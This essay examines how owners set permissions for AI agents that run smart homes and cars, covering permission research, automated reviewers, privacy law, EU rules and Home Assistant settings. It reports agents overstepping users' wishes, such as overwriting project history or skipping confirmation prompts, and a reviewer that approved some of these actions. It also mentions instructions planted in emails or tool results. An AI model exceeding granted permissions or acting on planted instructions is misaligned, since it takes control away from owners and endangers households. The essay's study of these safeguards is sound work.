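Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls, with 3,538 steps in total. It made the right decision on 98.2% of steps. It let 98.3% of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of calls that exceeded a permission. Results were weaker across whole tasks, with every step right in 96.1% of sequences that used one service but only 82.6% of those that used several. A home agent that reads a calendar, checks a car's battery and sets the heating uses several services.

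A language model wrote the test sequences, and Li and colleagues worked out the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own procedure. The high scores therefore measure how reliably ConLeash carries out its scheme, but they can't show whether the scheme sets boundaries where users would want them.

A second test used 50 real work sessions from six software developers. Of 1,435 tool calls, 291 went beyond what the developer had previously approved, again by ConLeash's definition. ConLeash caught 278 (95.5%) of these. "Always allow" permissions caught none, because they don't take the details of a call into account. An automated reviewer, the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, caught six. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this reviewer looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, and that deleting a folder in the wrong project looks like routine file work without knowing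 which project the user meant.

Sixteen people also used both ConLeash and ordinary prompts. They chose "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with ordinary prompts, but every such permission in ConLeash had limits. These permissions let 41.9% of tool calls through without a prompt, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash. The participants also wrote 48 prohibitions in their own words, and ConLeash correctly applied 45. One of the three that failed was "don't touch my photos", a natural way to phrase such a rule.

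None of these tests involved home devices, and ConLeash would need some changes to suit them. It can't express time limits, so it can't enforce the vacuum's hours or the 30-day expiry. It also uses a language model to describe each call, which takes 4.69 seconds, while the check against the rules that follows takes only about 8 milliseconds. Li and colleagues suggest preparing the descriptions beforehand, which makes sense for devices like lamps, where a five-second delay is too long.

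### Rules that reach the device

Even when an owner sets a well-written rule, the system controlling the lock may enforce a looser one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person, Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service accepts the credential as valid and would deliver anything to anyone. To avoid this, Zhou and Zhang require that the credentials and checks allow only effects that the approved rule permits.

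Tesla's Fleet API would fail that condition for a rule such as "defrost the car but never unlock it", because its commands scope covers both actions, so only the agent's own software would enforce the rule.

*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart-home prototype that checks commands next to the device. A coordinating agent compares each proposed action with a written policy and issues a short-lived authorisation. The authorisation specifies the device, the operation, the permitted range of values, an expiry time and the state of the home on which the decision relied. A small piece of ordinary code in front of the device rejects any command without a valid authorisation. This code could enforce the 16 to 22 °C range however the agent had arrived at its request.

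In five trials of each type, the prototype rejected every command that relied on outdated information and every expired or invalid authorisation, and it blocked nothing it should have allowed. The trials were very few, used one set-up with about ten devices, and did not include deliberate attacks.

*HearthNet* handles conflicts differently from the rule table. In one demonstration, a user said they were working from home, and the agents set the lights accordingly. An evening schedule then triggered a command to dim them. The coordinating agent, a language model, looked up the history and kept the lights as they were, on the grounds that a recent request should outweigh a schedule. Most people would probably want this for their lights, but letting a model decide which instruction matters more is a worse idea for a door lock.

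### Fixed code and automated reviewers

An automated reviewer is a model that decides, in the user's place, whether an agent's action may go ahead. Its main attraction is that nobody has to write rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would use a reviewer from 14 August, and an October update extended this to most Claude apps. Since Claude can connect to Google's Home MCP, reviewers may soon decide on actions involving lamps and cameras too.

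Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that uses a fixed list to let through actions that can't change anything, such as reading files. Most actions with real potential for harm go to a model that makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with a bias towards blocking. If that decision is to block, the model then reasons through the case. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the quick decision alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second step cut this to 0.4%.

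The reviewer also approved 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to tidy up a proposed code change as approval to overwrite the project's history. A similar mistake in a home would be treating "get the house ready for the night" as permission to switch off the hall camera.

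A reviewer can still do far better than a distracted person. Anthropic slipped one dangerous command into the prompts of each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the reviewer blocked 89%. This is strong evidence that reviewers work better than prompts, but it has less bearing on rules, because the experiment did not include people who had set their own limits beforehand.

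*NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into fixed checks. Each rule either blocks certain tools while a condition holds or blocks them until it holds. Each rule also keeps the policy sentence it came from, so that a person can see why the software refused. The software takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages. For example, if a rule allows the main valve to close only when the leak sensor reads wet, the agent can't satisfy it by stating that there is a leak.

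Anthropic's reviewer ignores the agent's statements too, so that the agent can't persuade it. It also doesn't see the results of tools, because these might contain planted instructions. That is a reasonable trade-off for code, but in a home the results of tools include the outdoor temperature and readings from the motion sensor in the spare room. A reviewer built the same way would see a request to turn the heating off without seeing that it was eight below zero outside. People often favour reviewers because a model can take the situation into account, but it can only do so with the information it receives.

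Fixed rules and a reviewer can work together. In Claude Code, the user's own rules apply before the reviewer does, except for permissions so broad that they would let the agent run almost anything. Anthropic also designed the reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to outsiders, and users can add others. The same order would suit a home. Fixed rules would settle whatever the owner had thought about, and a reviewer would handle small matters that no rule covered. The owner would also need a record of whether a rule or the reviewer made each decision, the sort of openness that Michael and Roesner found lacking.

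### What the owner didn't foresee

Critics of standing rules object that nobody can foresee the circumstances in which a rule will apply. For example, a couple might have their agent turn the heating down whenever they go out, without foreseeing that the wife's father would be staying in the spare room.

A rule can limit the damage even when the people who set it didn't foresee the cause. When the agent wrongly concludes that the house is empty, it tries to lower the heating to 12 °C. Rule 1 doesn't cover 12 °C, so the platform asks for approval. If the agent chooses 16 °C instead, the platform doesn't ask, and the father wakes up chilly but unharmed. The couple only had to decide how cold their house should ever get, which they could do without knowing who would be in it.

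Setting a range of allowed values works for heating because the harm depends on the temperature. But no range would stop the agent from locking the door, as Rule 3 allows, while the teenager is still out at 23:00. The parents could require the teenager's phone to be at home before the door locks, but this would fail if the phone's battery died. Each exception can also conflict with existing rules, and as exceptions accumulate, a table that four people could once read at a glance becomes too complicated for anyone but its author to understand.

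Software could try to fill the gaps by predicting what the user would decide. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that learns from a user's past choices and the current context, and leaves the decision to the user when its confidence is low. This might work well for clips that a parent asks for every afternoon. However, the main argument for standing rules is that a person thought about the matter calmly beforehand, and that doesn't apply to a predicted decision the owner never made.

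Zhou and Zhang propose a more modest use of context, in which information that an agent finds can help it choose within a permission but should not extend the permission. If the owner has allowed the agent to unlock the door for a plumber on Tuesday, the agent can learn from a calendar entry that the plumber is coming at ten. If it finds an entry that reads "also let the electrician in on Friday", it still doesn't have permission to do that and has to ask the owner.

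Owners can also set a rule to "ask", so that the agent checks with them when the situation arises. This allows for what they can't foresee, but it brings back the prompts that rules were supposed to reduce. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) chose "ask" for most of their rules.

Some situations that the rules don't anticipate are too urgent to wait for the owner's answer. If the smoke alarm goes off at 3 a.m., rule 4 keeps the door locked even when a neighbour has come to help. The owner can add an exception that unlocks the door whenever the alarm sounds, but then anyone who can set off the alarm from outside can walk in.

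## The case for limits that consent cannot lift

An owner who lets an agent unlock the front door whenever the smoke alarm sounds accepts a higher risk of burglary in return for a lower risk of dying in a fire. Supporters of hard limits argue that owners should not be allowed to make some such choices, even after careful thought. Their best-known arguments come from privacy law, particularly criticism of "notice and consent", the model in which a company publishes its terms and treats people as having agreed to them. Lemley writes in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* that privacy scholars are abandoning this model "in droves". It is less clear whether their reasons also apply to agents that control doors or boilers.

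### Three arguments from privacy law

In *On Notice*, Barocas and Nissenbaum (2009) looked at online advertising, where a website's privacy policy did not cover the companies that tracked its visitors. Each company had its own policy, any of these policies could change at short notice, and the number of companies kept growing. Barocas and Nissenbaum concluded that even opt-in consent would lack legitimacy, because nobody could tell people what they were agreeing to.

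*Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014) goes further, arguing that a notice can be simple or accurate but not both, since the details that matter would confuse even experts. A company also can't give notice of uses it hasn't thought of yet. And other people's consent can expose someone who never consented. Target studied the purchases of customers who had signed up to its baby-shower registry, then looked for the same habits among everyone else. A shopper who had told Target nothing could still appear on its list of women who were probably pregnant.

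This argument counts heavily against the broad approval a person gives when connecting an agent to a home, because that approval covers several companies' terms and actions the model hasn't yet chosen. It counts much less against approval of a single physical action, because a request such as "Unlock the front door for ten minutes?" is both simple and accurate.

In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent*, Richards and Hartzog (2019) describe three ways consent goes wrong. It can be unwitting, when people don't know what they have agreed to; coerced, when they have no real alternative; or incapacitated, when they can't give valid consent, as with a young child. They argue that consent is most reliable when people have to choose infrequently, can easily imagine the possible harm, and have good reason to take the choice seriously. They wrote about consumer privacy but expect the framework to be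 useful in other areas of law.

By those conditions, consent to unlocking a door is about as good as consent to a device's actions gets. Most people need to unlock a door remotely only occasionally, the risk of burglary is easy to picture, and the person who decides will usually bear the loss. Consent to sharing two months of camera footage is much weaker, because the harm is vague and distant while the convenience is immediate. Yet Google blocks agents from unlocking doors and lets them share the footage after a single approval. If weak consent were the only reason for hard limits, it would make more sense to block sharing the footage and let users approve the unlocking.

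Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, starts from the premise that people can't understand what will happen to their data and couldn't keep up with consent requests even if they did. He argues that stricter consent can make matters worse, because a company with a record of someone clicking "agree" feels entitled to do more. He doesn't want to abolish consent, though, because people would rarely be free to make their own decisions if the law overrode every flawed one.

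He would treat most privacy consent as "murky", a weak licence that comes with four duties. The company must seek consent without trickery and in a way that suits the risk. It must not use data in ways people wouldn't reasonably expect, must put their interests before its own, and must not expose them or society to unreasonable risk. If the company breaches the duty on expectations or the duty on risk, the consent is invalid.

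Solove says his arguments are "tailored to privacy consent only", but his best examples of limits on consent involve physical products. Shoppers can choose unhealthy food but can't agree to buy tainted food. US drug regulators keep some medicines off the market, and car buyers choose among models that all have to meet minimum safety standards. These rules apply even to buyers who fully understand the risks. The case for hard limits on devices therefore needs a different premise from the case about data. That premise could be that the harm is serious, that the maker can prevent it more easily than the owner, or that it falls on people who had no say.

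Some scholars still want to improve consent. In an invited response to Solove, Elvy (2024) devotes one of two main parts to making it more meaningful. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) finds growing doubts about consent throughout US law but still calls it indispensable.

### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum has also developed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, under which information should flow according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. Judging a flow means asking whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared, with consent being only one possible term.

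Suppose a father uses a hall camera to see that his 13-year-old daughter got home at four. The information is about her, it goes to a parent, and its purpose is to show that she is safe. He then connects an agent and asks it what she did after school, a request similar to one of Google's examples. The footage now also goes to the company that runs the agent, and the father gets a written account of her afternoon, including which friend came over and how long the friend stayed. He has approved all this, but the recipient and the kind of information have both changed, so his approval doesn't settle whether the new flow is acceptable. The theory can also justify a flow that nobody approved. If the girl collapses in the hall, sending the clip to the ambulance crew fits the purpose of keeping her safe.

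Nissenbaum's theory is hard to apply to homes with agents because they are new and have few settled norms. She allows a new practice to displace an old norm if it serves the purposes of the setting better, but then a family has to argue about what the camera is for. Her theory is also about information, and switching off a boiler is mainly an action. Households do have comparable norms for actions. A neighbour who has a key to water the plants knows without being told not to hold a party there, but somebody has to tell an agent about such limits.

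### Alternatives to relying on consent

The simplest alternative is to ban an action outright. Google's rules for developers exclude products that send passenger vehicles commands to move or let people control a pool cover from inside the home. The pool rule probably exists because someone indoors can't see whether a child is in the water. It is well drawn because it still lets the owner close the cover while standing beside the pool.

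A ban can also cover uses of data. The same rules forbid developers to train AI models on data from Google Home products, with no exception for users who consent. Regulators can impose such limits on one company, as the US Federal Trade Commission did when it barred General Motors for five years from giving drivers' data to consumer reporting agencies.

Data minimisation means collecting and sharing only what a task needs, and the GDPR requires it even when the person has consented. An agent that counts loads of laundry needs the washing machine's run times but not the doorbell footage. Google tells developers not to request data that their main features don't need, but Home MCP gives the laundry agent access to the whole home's history.

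A duty of loyalty deals with conflicts of interest. Suppose an electricity supplier offers a free AI agent that manages a customer's car charger. One night the agent delays charging until nine in the morning, when power will be cheaper for the supplier, and the customer finds the car at 40% when she has to leave at seven. Under Solove's duty of loyalty, her agreement to "smart charging" would not excuse the supplier for putting its own costs before her journey. A duty of care would apply if there were no conflict of interest but the agent's developer had neglected to check what time she leaves.

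Solove wants companies to remain uncertain about how far murky consent protects them, so that they act carefully. That may work for data, but it suits door locks less well, because a lock's designer needs to know before it goes on sale whether an agent may open it. A court ruling three years later would do little to help someone who had already been burgled.

Secure defaults and product liability leave the owner more choice. A default applies when nobody has chosen a setting, which is most of the time with home devices, and the owner can usually change it. Liability doesn't forbid anything in advance, but it gives the maker a financial reason to prevent harm, regardless of what the owner agreed to.

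### What EU law requires in December 2026

Three EU laws turn several of these ideas into duties. The table shows how far each one reaches.

| Law | Home devices | Cars | AI agents | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Nearly all that connect to a network | No; vehicle-approval law applies instead | Software that a company sells for installation; generally not a purely online service | Reporting since 11 September 2026; other product duties from 11 December 2027 |
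| AI Act | Devices that contain AI; heavy duties only for some safety functions | Bans and disclosure apply; high-risk duties come through vehicle law | Bans and disclosure; heavy duties only in high-risk uses | Bans since 2 February 2025; disclosure since 2 August 2026; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Product Liability Directive | Yes | Yes | Yes, including online services; not non-commercial open-source software | Products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026 |

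The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a rule about device design. Since September, makers have had to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains. They have 24 hours to send a first warning. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the reporting duty covers products already on the market, even ones the maker no longer supports.

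The duties that start in December 2027 will matter more to owners. Matheson's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act* lists security by default and by design among them, and the Act also requires data minimisation. A maker can agree to drop the secure default only with a business customer, and only for a tailor-made product. Householders can't waive it when they buy a product, though they may change the settings at home. Smart locks, security cameras and general-purpose home assistants are among the "important products" that face stricter assessment. Cars fall outside the Act because EU vehicle rules already require carmakers to manage cybersecurity and software updates.

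The AI Act offers only limited protection here. It bans AI that uses manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm, even if users have accepted the terms. A system that talks to people must also make clear that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Heavier duties, such as risk management and human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems. An agent that adjusts a thermostat is unlikely to be high-risk, but AI that detects a failed flame in a gas boiler might be, as a safety component of a product that already needs outside assessment. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

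The Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault. The directive now treats software and AI systems like physical goods, Product Law Perspective (2026) explains. A missing security update can be a defect, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and companies can't exclude their liability by contract. *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets* (Corren, 2023) describes the burdens of "having consented", which include firms using a person's consent against them in court. Under the directive, smart-lock users who opt out of the PIN and relieve the maker of responsibility could still claim compensation for a defective lock, although a court could reduce the amount if their own carelessness contributed to the harm.

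The directive covers injury, including psychological harm, and damage to property. A burst pipe would clearly qualify if a defective agent caused it. A television stolen after an agent opened the door is a harder case, since theft doesn't damage the television. An intrusion on privacy does not count by itself, so the girl whose father's agent wrote up her afternoon would have no claim under the directive. The European Commission had proposed a separate law on AI liability that might have filled some gaps. Nemko, a product-testing company, notes that the proposal's withdrawal in February 2025 left this directive as the main instrument.

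Someone who buys a smart lock in Lyon in the first week of December 2026 gets little of this protection. The maker must report an attack on the lock, but the Cyber Resilience Act does not yet require it to ship the lock with secure settings. The old liability directive applies because, as Pinsent Masons confirms, it still covers products sold before the changeover. A substantial modification could bring the lock under the new rules.

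### Google's block on unlocking

None of the three laws forbids an agent from unlocking a door. Google's block is a company policy on a service that Constantin reported isn't yet available in Europe.

The block only stops owners from having an outside agent unlock the door. They can still unlock it from a phone, or by voice with a PIN if the lock's maker supports it. Google therefore still lets owners decide to open their own doors, but it won't rely on an outside agent's claim that they have decided to.

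The best reason for the block is that a tool call carries no proof of a person's approval. Google's server would receive the same request whether the owner wanted the plumber let in, the agent had misread a calendar, or a stranger had planted an instruction in an email. Acting on the wrong request is tolerable for a lamp but not for a front door at 3 a.m., and a fixed refusal works without having to tell these cases apart.

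If the lock could verify that a particular person had approved a particular opening, the main reason for refusing would be gone. The remaining argument would be that owners shouldn't be allowed to take the risk, which is much harder to defend.

### Paternalism, disability and platform power

Solove points out that people may ride motorcycles, which are far more dangerous than cars, as long as the motorcycles meet the safety rules. Someone who accepts a slightly higher chance of burglary to avoid missing a parcel is hardly more reckless than a motorcyclist. The comparison is imperfect because others may be asleep in the house, but many people live alone, and the block applies to them too.

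For some people, the block has much worse consequences than a missed parcel. One example would be a woman with advanced muscular dystrophy who lives alone and can't reach the door when her carers come, four times a day. She controls her computer with a switch beside her cheek, so opening the lock's app, finding the right door and entering a PIN may take her several minutes while the carer waits outside. She can't speak the PIN instead if the voice assistant doesn't recognise her speech. An agent could detect that the carer has arrived and prepare the command, so that she only has to press the switch once. A ban on unlocking, which is only an inconvenience for most owners, leaves her dependent on an outdoor key box that anyone with the code can open and that may well be less secure than the agent.

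Solove's test of unreasonable risk gives the right result here because it compares the risk with the benefit. The same unlocking may not be worth the risk for a man expecting a courier but may be well worth it for her, and a uniform block can't make that distinction.

Another concern is that Google wrote the rule and also makes assistants that compete with the agents it restricts. It can change the rule without the debate a legislature would have to hold before banning the same thing. Its own voice assistant can use the PIN route, which is closed to Claude and OpenClaw. Google may have chosen this purely for safety, and it does know more about its own assistant than about other companies' models. But the rule still gives an owner who wants help with the front door a reason to choose Google's product.

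### An exception procedure

An exception for agents should be harder to click through than the opt-out from a lock's PIN. For the woman's 8 a.m. carer, it could work like this:

1. She applies through her own account settings, using her usual switch. The agent can't submit or fill in the application, because it would be preparing its own exemption.
2. She names one door and a period, such as the front door between 07:45 and 08:15, with one opening a day. The back door stays off limits.
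3. The screen states the most likely harm in a sentence, namely that someone other than the carer could walk in while she is in bed. The exception starts a day later, after a notice to any other adults who live there.
4. The lock maker's server enforces the door, the hours and the count. Before each opening it also requires a signal that the agent can't produce, in her case a press of a switch connected separately from the agent.
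5. The exception lapses after 90 days unless she renews it, and she can see a record of every opening.

She shouldn't have to prove that she is disabled. Requiring medical evidence would make her give health data to a technology company in order to open her own door, and it would exclude people with a broken hip or a newborn on their lap. Anyone willing to complete the steps should qualify. This turns the hard limit into a very demanding form of consent, but it comes close to meeting Richards and Hartzog's conditions because she decides once every 90 days, the harm is easy to picture, and she has strong reason to think about it.

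If Google refuses an application, it should have to give a reason, and somebody outside the company should hear any appeal. Biomedical research offers a precedent. As Barocas and Nissenbaum point out, patients sign a consent form only after other experts have reviewed the risks, so the signature "is not the sole gatekeeper of welfare". An outside board could not review every application, but it could approve the procedure and examine the refusals.

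The confirmation in step 4 wouldn't work if she fell out of reach of the switch, which is when she would most need someone to get in. She could name her sister in advance as a second person who can confirm an opening. Her sister could then do something the agent can't, and would have to keep her phone on.

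## The case for owners running the agent themselves

The woman who can't reach her door could get such an exception only if Google chose to offer it. If she had her own smart-home server, she or someone she trusts could program most of the exception without asking a company.

People who favour owner-run systems argue that a permission setting on a company's platform lasts only as long as the company wants it to. They say owners have real control only if they hold the credentials, the data and the off switch. The fullest statement of this view is *Privacy in the smart home* (2025), from the Open Home Foundation, the Swiss non-profit that owns Home Assistant. The foundation wants smart-home data to stay in the home wherever feasible. It also wants any function that needs the internet to be off until the owner turns it on, and turning it off again to leave everything else working. It says makers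 shouldn't withhold functions to obtain data. Home Assistant's *The Open Home* (2021) puts the case for privacy more bluntly: "No one else needs to know if you turn on a light bulb". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, likewise argues that people who buy a device should be free to inspect, repair and modify its software.

In November 2023, many owners of Chamberlain's garage-door openers had the kind of problem such groups worry about. Their automations stopped working after the company blocked unofficial access to its servers and Home Assistant dropped its support for the openers. The openers themselves still worked. Owners who had wired a small controller directly to the opener kept their automations, because their commands didn't go through Chamberlain's servers.

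The foundation also has a commercial interest. Releasebot's *Home Assistant Release Notes* (2026) report that it receives most of the profit from subscriptions to Home Assistant Link, an online service for remote access and backups. But the service is optional, and a home keeps working if the owner cancels. Only the owner has the key that decrypts the backups.

### A server in the house

Home Assistant runs on a small computer in the home. Lamps, locks and sensors can connect to it over the home network or by short-range radio, so they still respond when the broadband fails. A device that takes commands only from its maker's servers still depends on them after the owner adds it to Home Assistant. The December 2026 version lets owners filter the list of supported products by whether they connect locally or through the cloud, which is worth doing before buying a lock.

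A language model is optional in Home Assistant. Its *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) explains that a fixed command system called Assist processes each request first. Assist can handle "Turn on the kitchen light" by itself. Only requests it can't handle, such as a remark that the kitchen is dark, go to a language model, if the owner has set one up. The model can run on the owner's hardware or on a company's servers.

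Running a model at home costs money, but owners no longer have to accept a much worse assistant. In September 2025, Home Assistant reported that recent local models needing 8 GB or more of graphics memory performed nearly as well as the big cloud models in a volunteer's tests of home requests. A small model on an RTX 3090, a graphics card that cost about $1,500 at launch, began to answer aloud in 0.56 seconds. These tests covered ordinary requests and provide little evidence of how well a small model resists manipulation.

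An owner who prefers a cloud model can still limit the data and control it gets. In one of Home Assistant's examples, the server sends a model a picture of a chicken coop every five minutes to count the birds inside, and accepts only a number in reply. The model has no tools, so the worst it can do is return a wrong count. The company running it still receives the pictures, but they reveal little about the owner.

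### Home Assistant's permission settings

Many owners want Claude or ChatGPT to operate the house, and Home Assistant can act as an MCP server for that purpose. *2026.10* (Nijhof, 2026) promised a one-click connection in the October 2026 version. *Home Assistant ouvre grand les portes de votre maison* (Grumiaux, 2026) advised owners to check a few settings first.

An owner can connect Claude to a server in the house without registering as a developer, which Google's Home MCP requires. Claude presents an identity that Anthropic publishes, and the owner logs in on the house server.

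Home Assistant comes with two built-in sets of tools. "Device control" can read and operate only the devices that the owner has exposed to voice assistants. The "Home Assistant" set can read every device, the logs and the history, and can perform any action the system supports. Only administrators can use it. Unless the owner changes the settings, an agent gets both sets, plus any that other software adds later.

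Suppose an owner has given the agent access to the thermostat and a hall lamp but not the front-door lock. She tells it, "The plumber's outside, let him in and turn the heating up to 20."

| How the owner connected the agent | Heating | Front door | What the agent can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device control only | Goes up to 20 °C | Stays locked; the agent can't see the lock | The thermostat and the lamp |
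| All sets, read-only | Doesn't change | Stays locked; the agent can see that it is | Every device, the logs and the history |
| All sets, with the default settings | Goes up to 20 °C | Opens, unless the lock needs a code | Every device, the logs and the history |

The last row has a real example. *J'ai laissé une IA prendre le contrôle de ma maison connectée* (Grumiaux, 2026) reported that Claude, connected through Home Assistant, could control lamps and a lock. This setup has no equivalent of Google's block on unlocking unless the owner creates one.

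The read-only setting stops an agent from controlling the door, but it doesn't protect privacy. The agent can still read the full history of a hall motion sensor, which shows when everybody leaves and comes home. The setting also applies only to the main address, and each set has its own address as well. An owner who turns the setting on and then copies the broader set's address into Claude has accidentally given Claude full control.

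The list of exposed devices is on the owner's server, so an agent limited to Device control can't get past it by misjudging what the owner meant. Claude's own confirmation prompts are a weaker safeguard, because they are part of Anthropic's app and Claude sometimes skipped one when Michael and Roesner tried it.

Neither set can hold a rule such as "16 to 22 °C" or "Tuesday between 10:00 and 10:15". An owner can get much the same effect by exposing a script, a short fixed program, to the agent instead of the device. A script for the plumber could open the front door only during those 15 minutes. The agent could run the script but not control the lock itself, and ordinary code in the house would check the time. This works only with Device control, because an agent with the broader set could call the unlocking action directly.

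What the agent can control then depends on which entities the owner has exposed. Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist* explains that the list of exposed entities is meant to stop voice commands from operating locks and garage doors by accident. According to Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist*, the list starts out empty, but some users have reported otherwise. Linwood, in *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, complained that the defaults had exposed one of two door locks but not the other. The forum post *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)* describes more than 300 entities exposed by default and a settings page that changed them one at a time. Two forum posts can't show what a new installation does today, and the posters may have changed something and forgotten. Still, an owner should check the list before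 connecting an agent.

Home Assistant is stricter about a home agent's access to outside tools than about an outside agent's access to the home. *Model Context Protocol Client* describes how owners can give their home's agent tools from an outside service, such as a web search. The agent can't use any of those tools until the owner selects them. It is hard to see why an outside agent should start with more freedom than the home's own agent.

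### Claude's audit of a home

Bhutani (2026) described giving an agent the kind of upkeep that home servers require in *I let Claude audit my messy Home Assistant setup*. Years of adding and dropping gadgets had left the system full of duplicates, dead entries and broken automations.

Claude normally connects to Home Assistant from the cloud, even from the desktop app, so the server has to be reachable from the internet. Bhutani refused to expose the server and instead used a small program on a Mac to relay Claude's requests over the home network. Bhutani then created a long-lived access token and pasted it into the Claude app's settings file. Claude could then switch devices, adjust the air conditioning and send announcements around the house. When asked about the main bedroom, it reported that the ceiling lights were at about 52% brightness and the air conditioning was at 24.2 °C. It also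 checked the whole device list for ghost entries and inconsistent names. Bhutani found the results much better than expected and would do it again, but this is one person's opinion rather than a measure of Claude's accuracy.

The relay kept strangers away from the server, but Claude runs on Anthropic's computers, so the bedroom readings had to leave the home for Claude to describe them. The token is also a weak point because Home Assistant's long-lived tokens last ten years. Since December, owners can at least see when each one was last used.

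In a poll beside the article, which drew 396 votes, 30% of respondents would give an AI full access to their smart home, 35% would allow read-only access with guardrails, 19% would allow access only for troubleshooting, and 16% would allow none. Readers of an article about Home Assistant are probably keener on this than most people, but their most popular answer still allowed less access than the default.

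### Upkeep and ready-made products

The audit also illustrates the main objection to running everything yourself, which is that somebody has to maintain the server. Bhutani compared the work to a job. Owners may be tempted to hand that work to a company's model by giving it administrator access, but that defeats part of the purpose of having a server at home.

*2026.12* (Nijhof, 2026) announces that the December version of Home Assistant has an AI assistant that helps set up the home. It can add connections to new products and reorganise rooms and devices. Because the default permissions cover tools added later, someone who connected an agent in October and never changed the settings has probably given it these powers just by installing the update. *HA-MCP*, a community-made alternative, offers 87 tools, and owners give it an administrator's token during setup. They can install it from Home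 Assistant's Marketplace after accepting a notice that Home Assistant doesn't test or audit the software there, even though it runs inside their system. People will click through this notice as they do other consent screens.

A home server doesn't free its owner from outside suppliers. In autumn 2026, every map in Home Assistant stopped working overnight because the map provider began to require a key. The developers switched to OpenStreetMap, which is free. The lights and locks didn't depend on the maps, which is the advantage of a local system, but few households could have repaired the maps themselves.

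Some companies now sell ready-made systems for running AI locally. *The smart home gets smarter before Apple's big push begins* (Pandey, 2026) presented HomeAgent, from the electronics maker Ugreen, as an example of what local AI could do for the home. Home Assistant's own small server, the Green, removes much of the setup but is too weak to run a capable language model, so its buyers need a second computer or a cloud model. A ready-made product suits people who would never edit a settings file. They still have to trust the seller's updates, and unless the software is open, they can't easily check what data leaves the house.

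Local control also gives a lot of power to whoever administers the server, who may have a map of where everyone in the family has been. The Open Home Foundation says that its position paper covers only outside companies and that it is still researching privacy between people who live together.

### What car owners can claim

Car owners have far fewer options. Home Assistant supports some cars, including Škodas, but commands to a car usually pass through the carmaker's servers. In 2023, Mazda sent a copyright takedown notice over a volunteer's code for its cars, and Home Assistant removed its Mazda support. Tesla is more open and publishes software that lets an owner's computer send commands over Bluetooth, including unlocking, once the owner has added a digital key to the car, though Tesla could withdraw this access in an update.

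The Open Home Foundation lists vehicles among the sources of smart-home data and calls smart-home privacy a "regulatory desert". That was a little too bleak even in October 2025, because the EU's Data Act had begun to apply the month before. The Act covers connected products, including cars and thermostats. Owners and lessees can demand the data the maker can readily obtain, free of charge and, where feasible, in real time. They can also have the maker send it to another company, although not to the largest platforms, such as Google. Since 12 September 2026, makers have had to design new products so that users can get the data directly, where this is relevant and technically feasible.

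The Act gives owners a right to data but no right to send commands. An owner in Lyon can require the carmaker to supply her car's battery level, and an agent on her home server can use it to work out when she should leave. But she needs the carmaker's permission for the agent to defrost the windscreen. Carmakers have a strong reason to keep outside software away from brakes and steering, since a mistake could kill people who never agreed to the risk, but that reason doesn't apply to warming a parked car.

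Repair laws go a little further, but they mainly help mechanics. EU vehicle rules require carmakers to give independent repairers access to diagnostic information. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Fiat Chrysler couldn't add its own conditions, such as requiring garages to register and connect to its server. The EU's newer repair directive, which has applied since 31 July 2026, covers washing machines, fridges and phones but not cars. In the United States, a 2015 exemption from copyright law, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation helped win, lets owners break software locks to repair or modify their vehicles, but it doesn't oblige carmakers to help them.

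Massachusetts voters approved a law in 2020 that does mention commands. It entitles owners, and the garages they choose, to access a car's mechanical data wirelessly and to send commands to its components when needed for maintenance, diagnosis or repair. The road-safety regulator NHTSA told carmakers in June 2023 not to comply, because an attacker might use remote access to take over steering or braking. Two months later the agency accepted short-range connections such as Bluetooth. The law could let a mechanic beside the car test a window motor from a laptop, but it wouldn't entitle the owner to have an agent warm the car on a cold morning.

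## Do approvals express a real choice?

Even an owner who runs the agent at home has to tell it what it may do, usually by approving something on a screen. Supporters of confirmation prompts treat each approval as a small act of consent. Critics think most approvals are reflexive and show only that somebody pressed a button. The research doesn't fully support either view.

### Four problems under one name

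Consent fatigue is the decline in attention and care that occurs when people get too many permission requests from software. People also use the term for almost any thoughtless approval, which lumps together habituation, overload, uninformative wording and the lack of a real alternative.

Habituation means that a person responds less to something the more it recurs. Someone who has approved the hall lights 200 times stops reading the prompt, even when they have time to read it. Overload means that there is more to judge than the person has time or attention for. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found both among software practitioners who use AI agents, first interviewing 18 and then surveying 115. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests all looked alike: "So after that, I stopped caring." The interviewee also said there were too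 many requests to go through. Of the survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default. People rarely overstate their own carelessness, so the true figures are probably higher.

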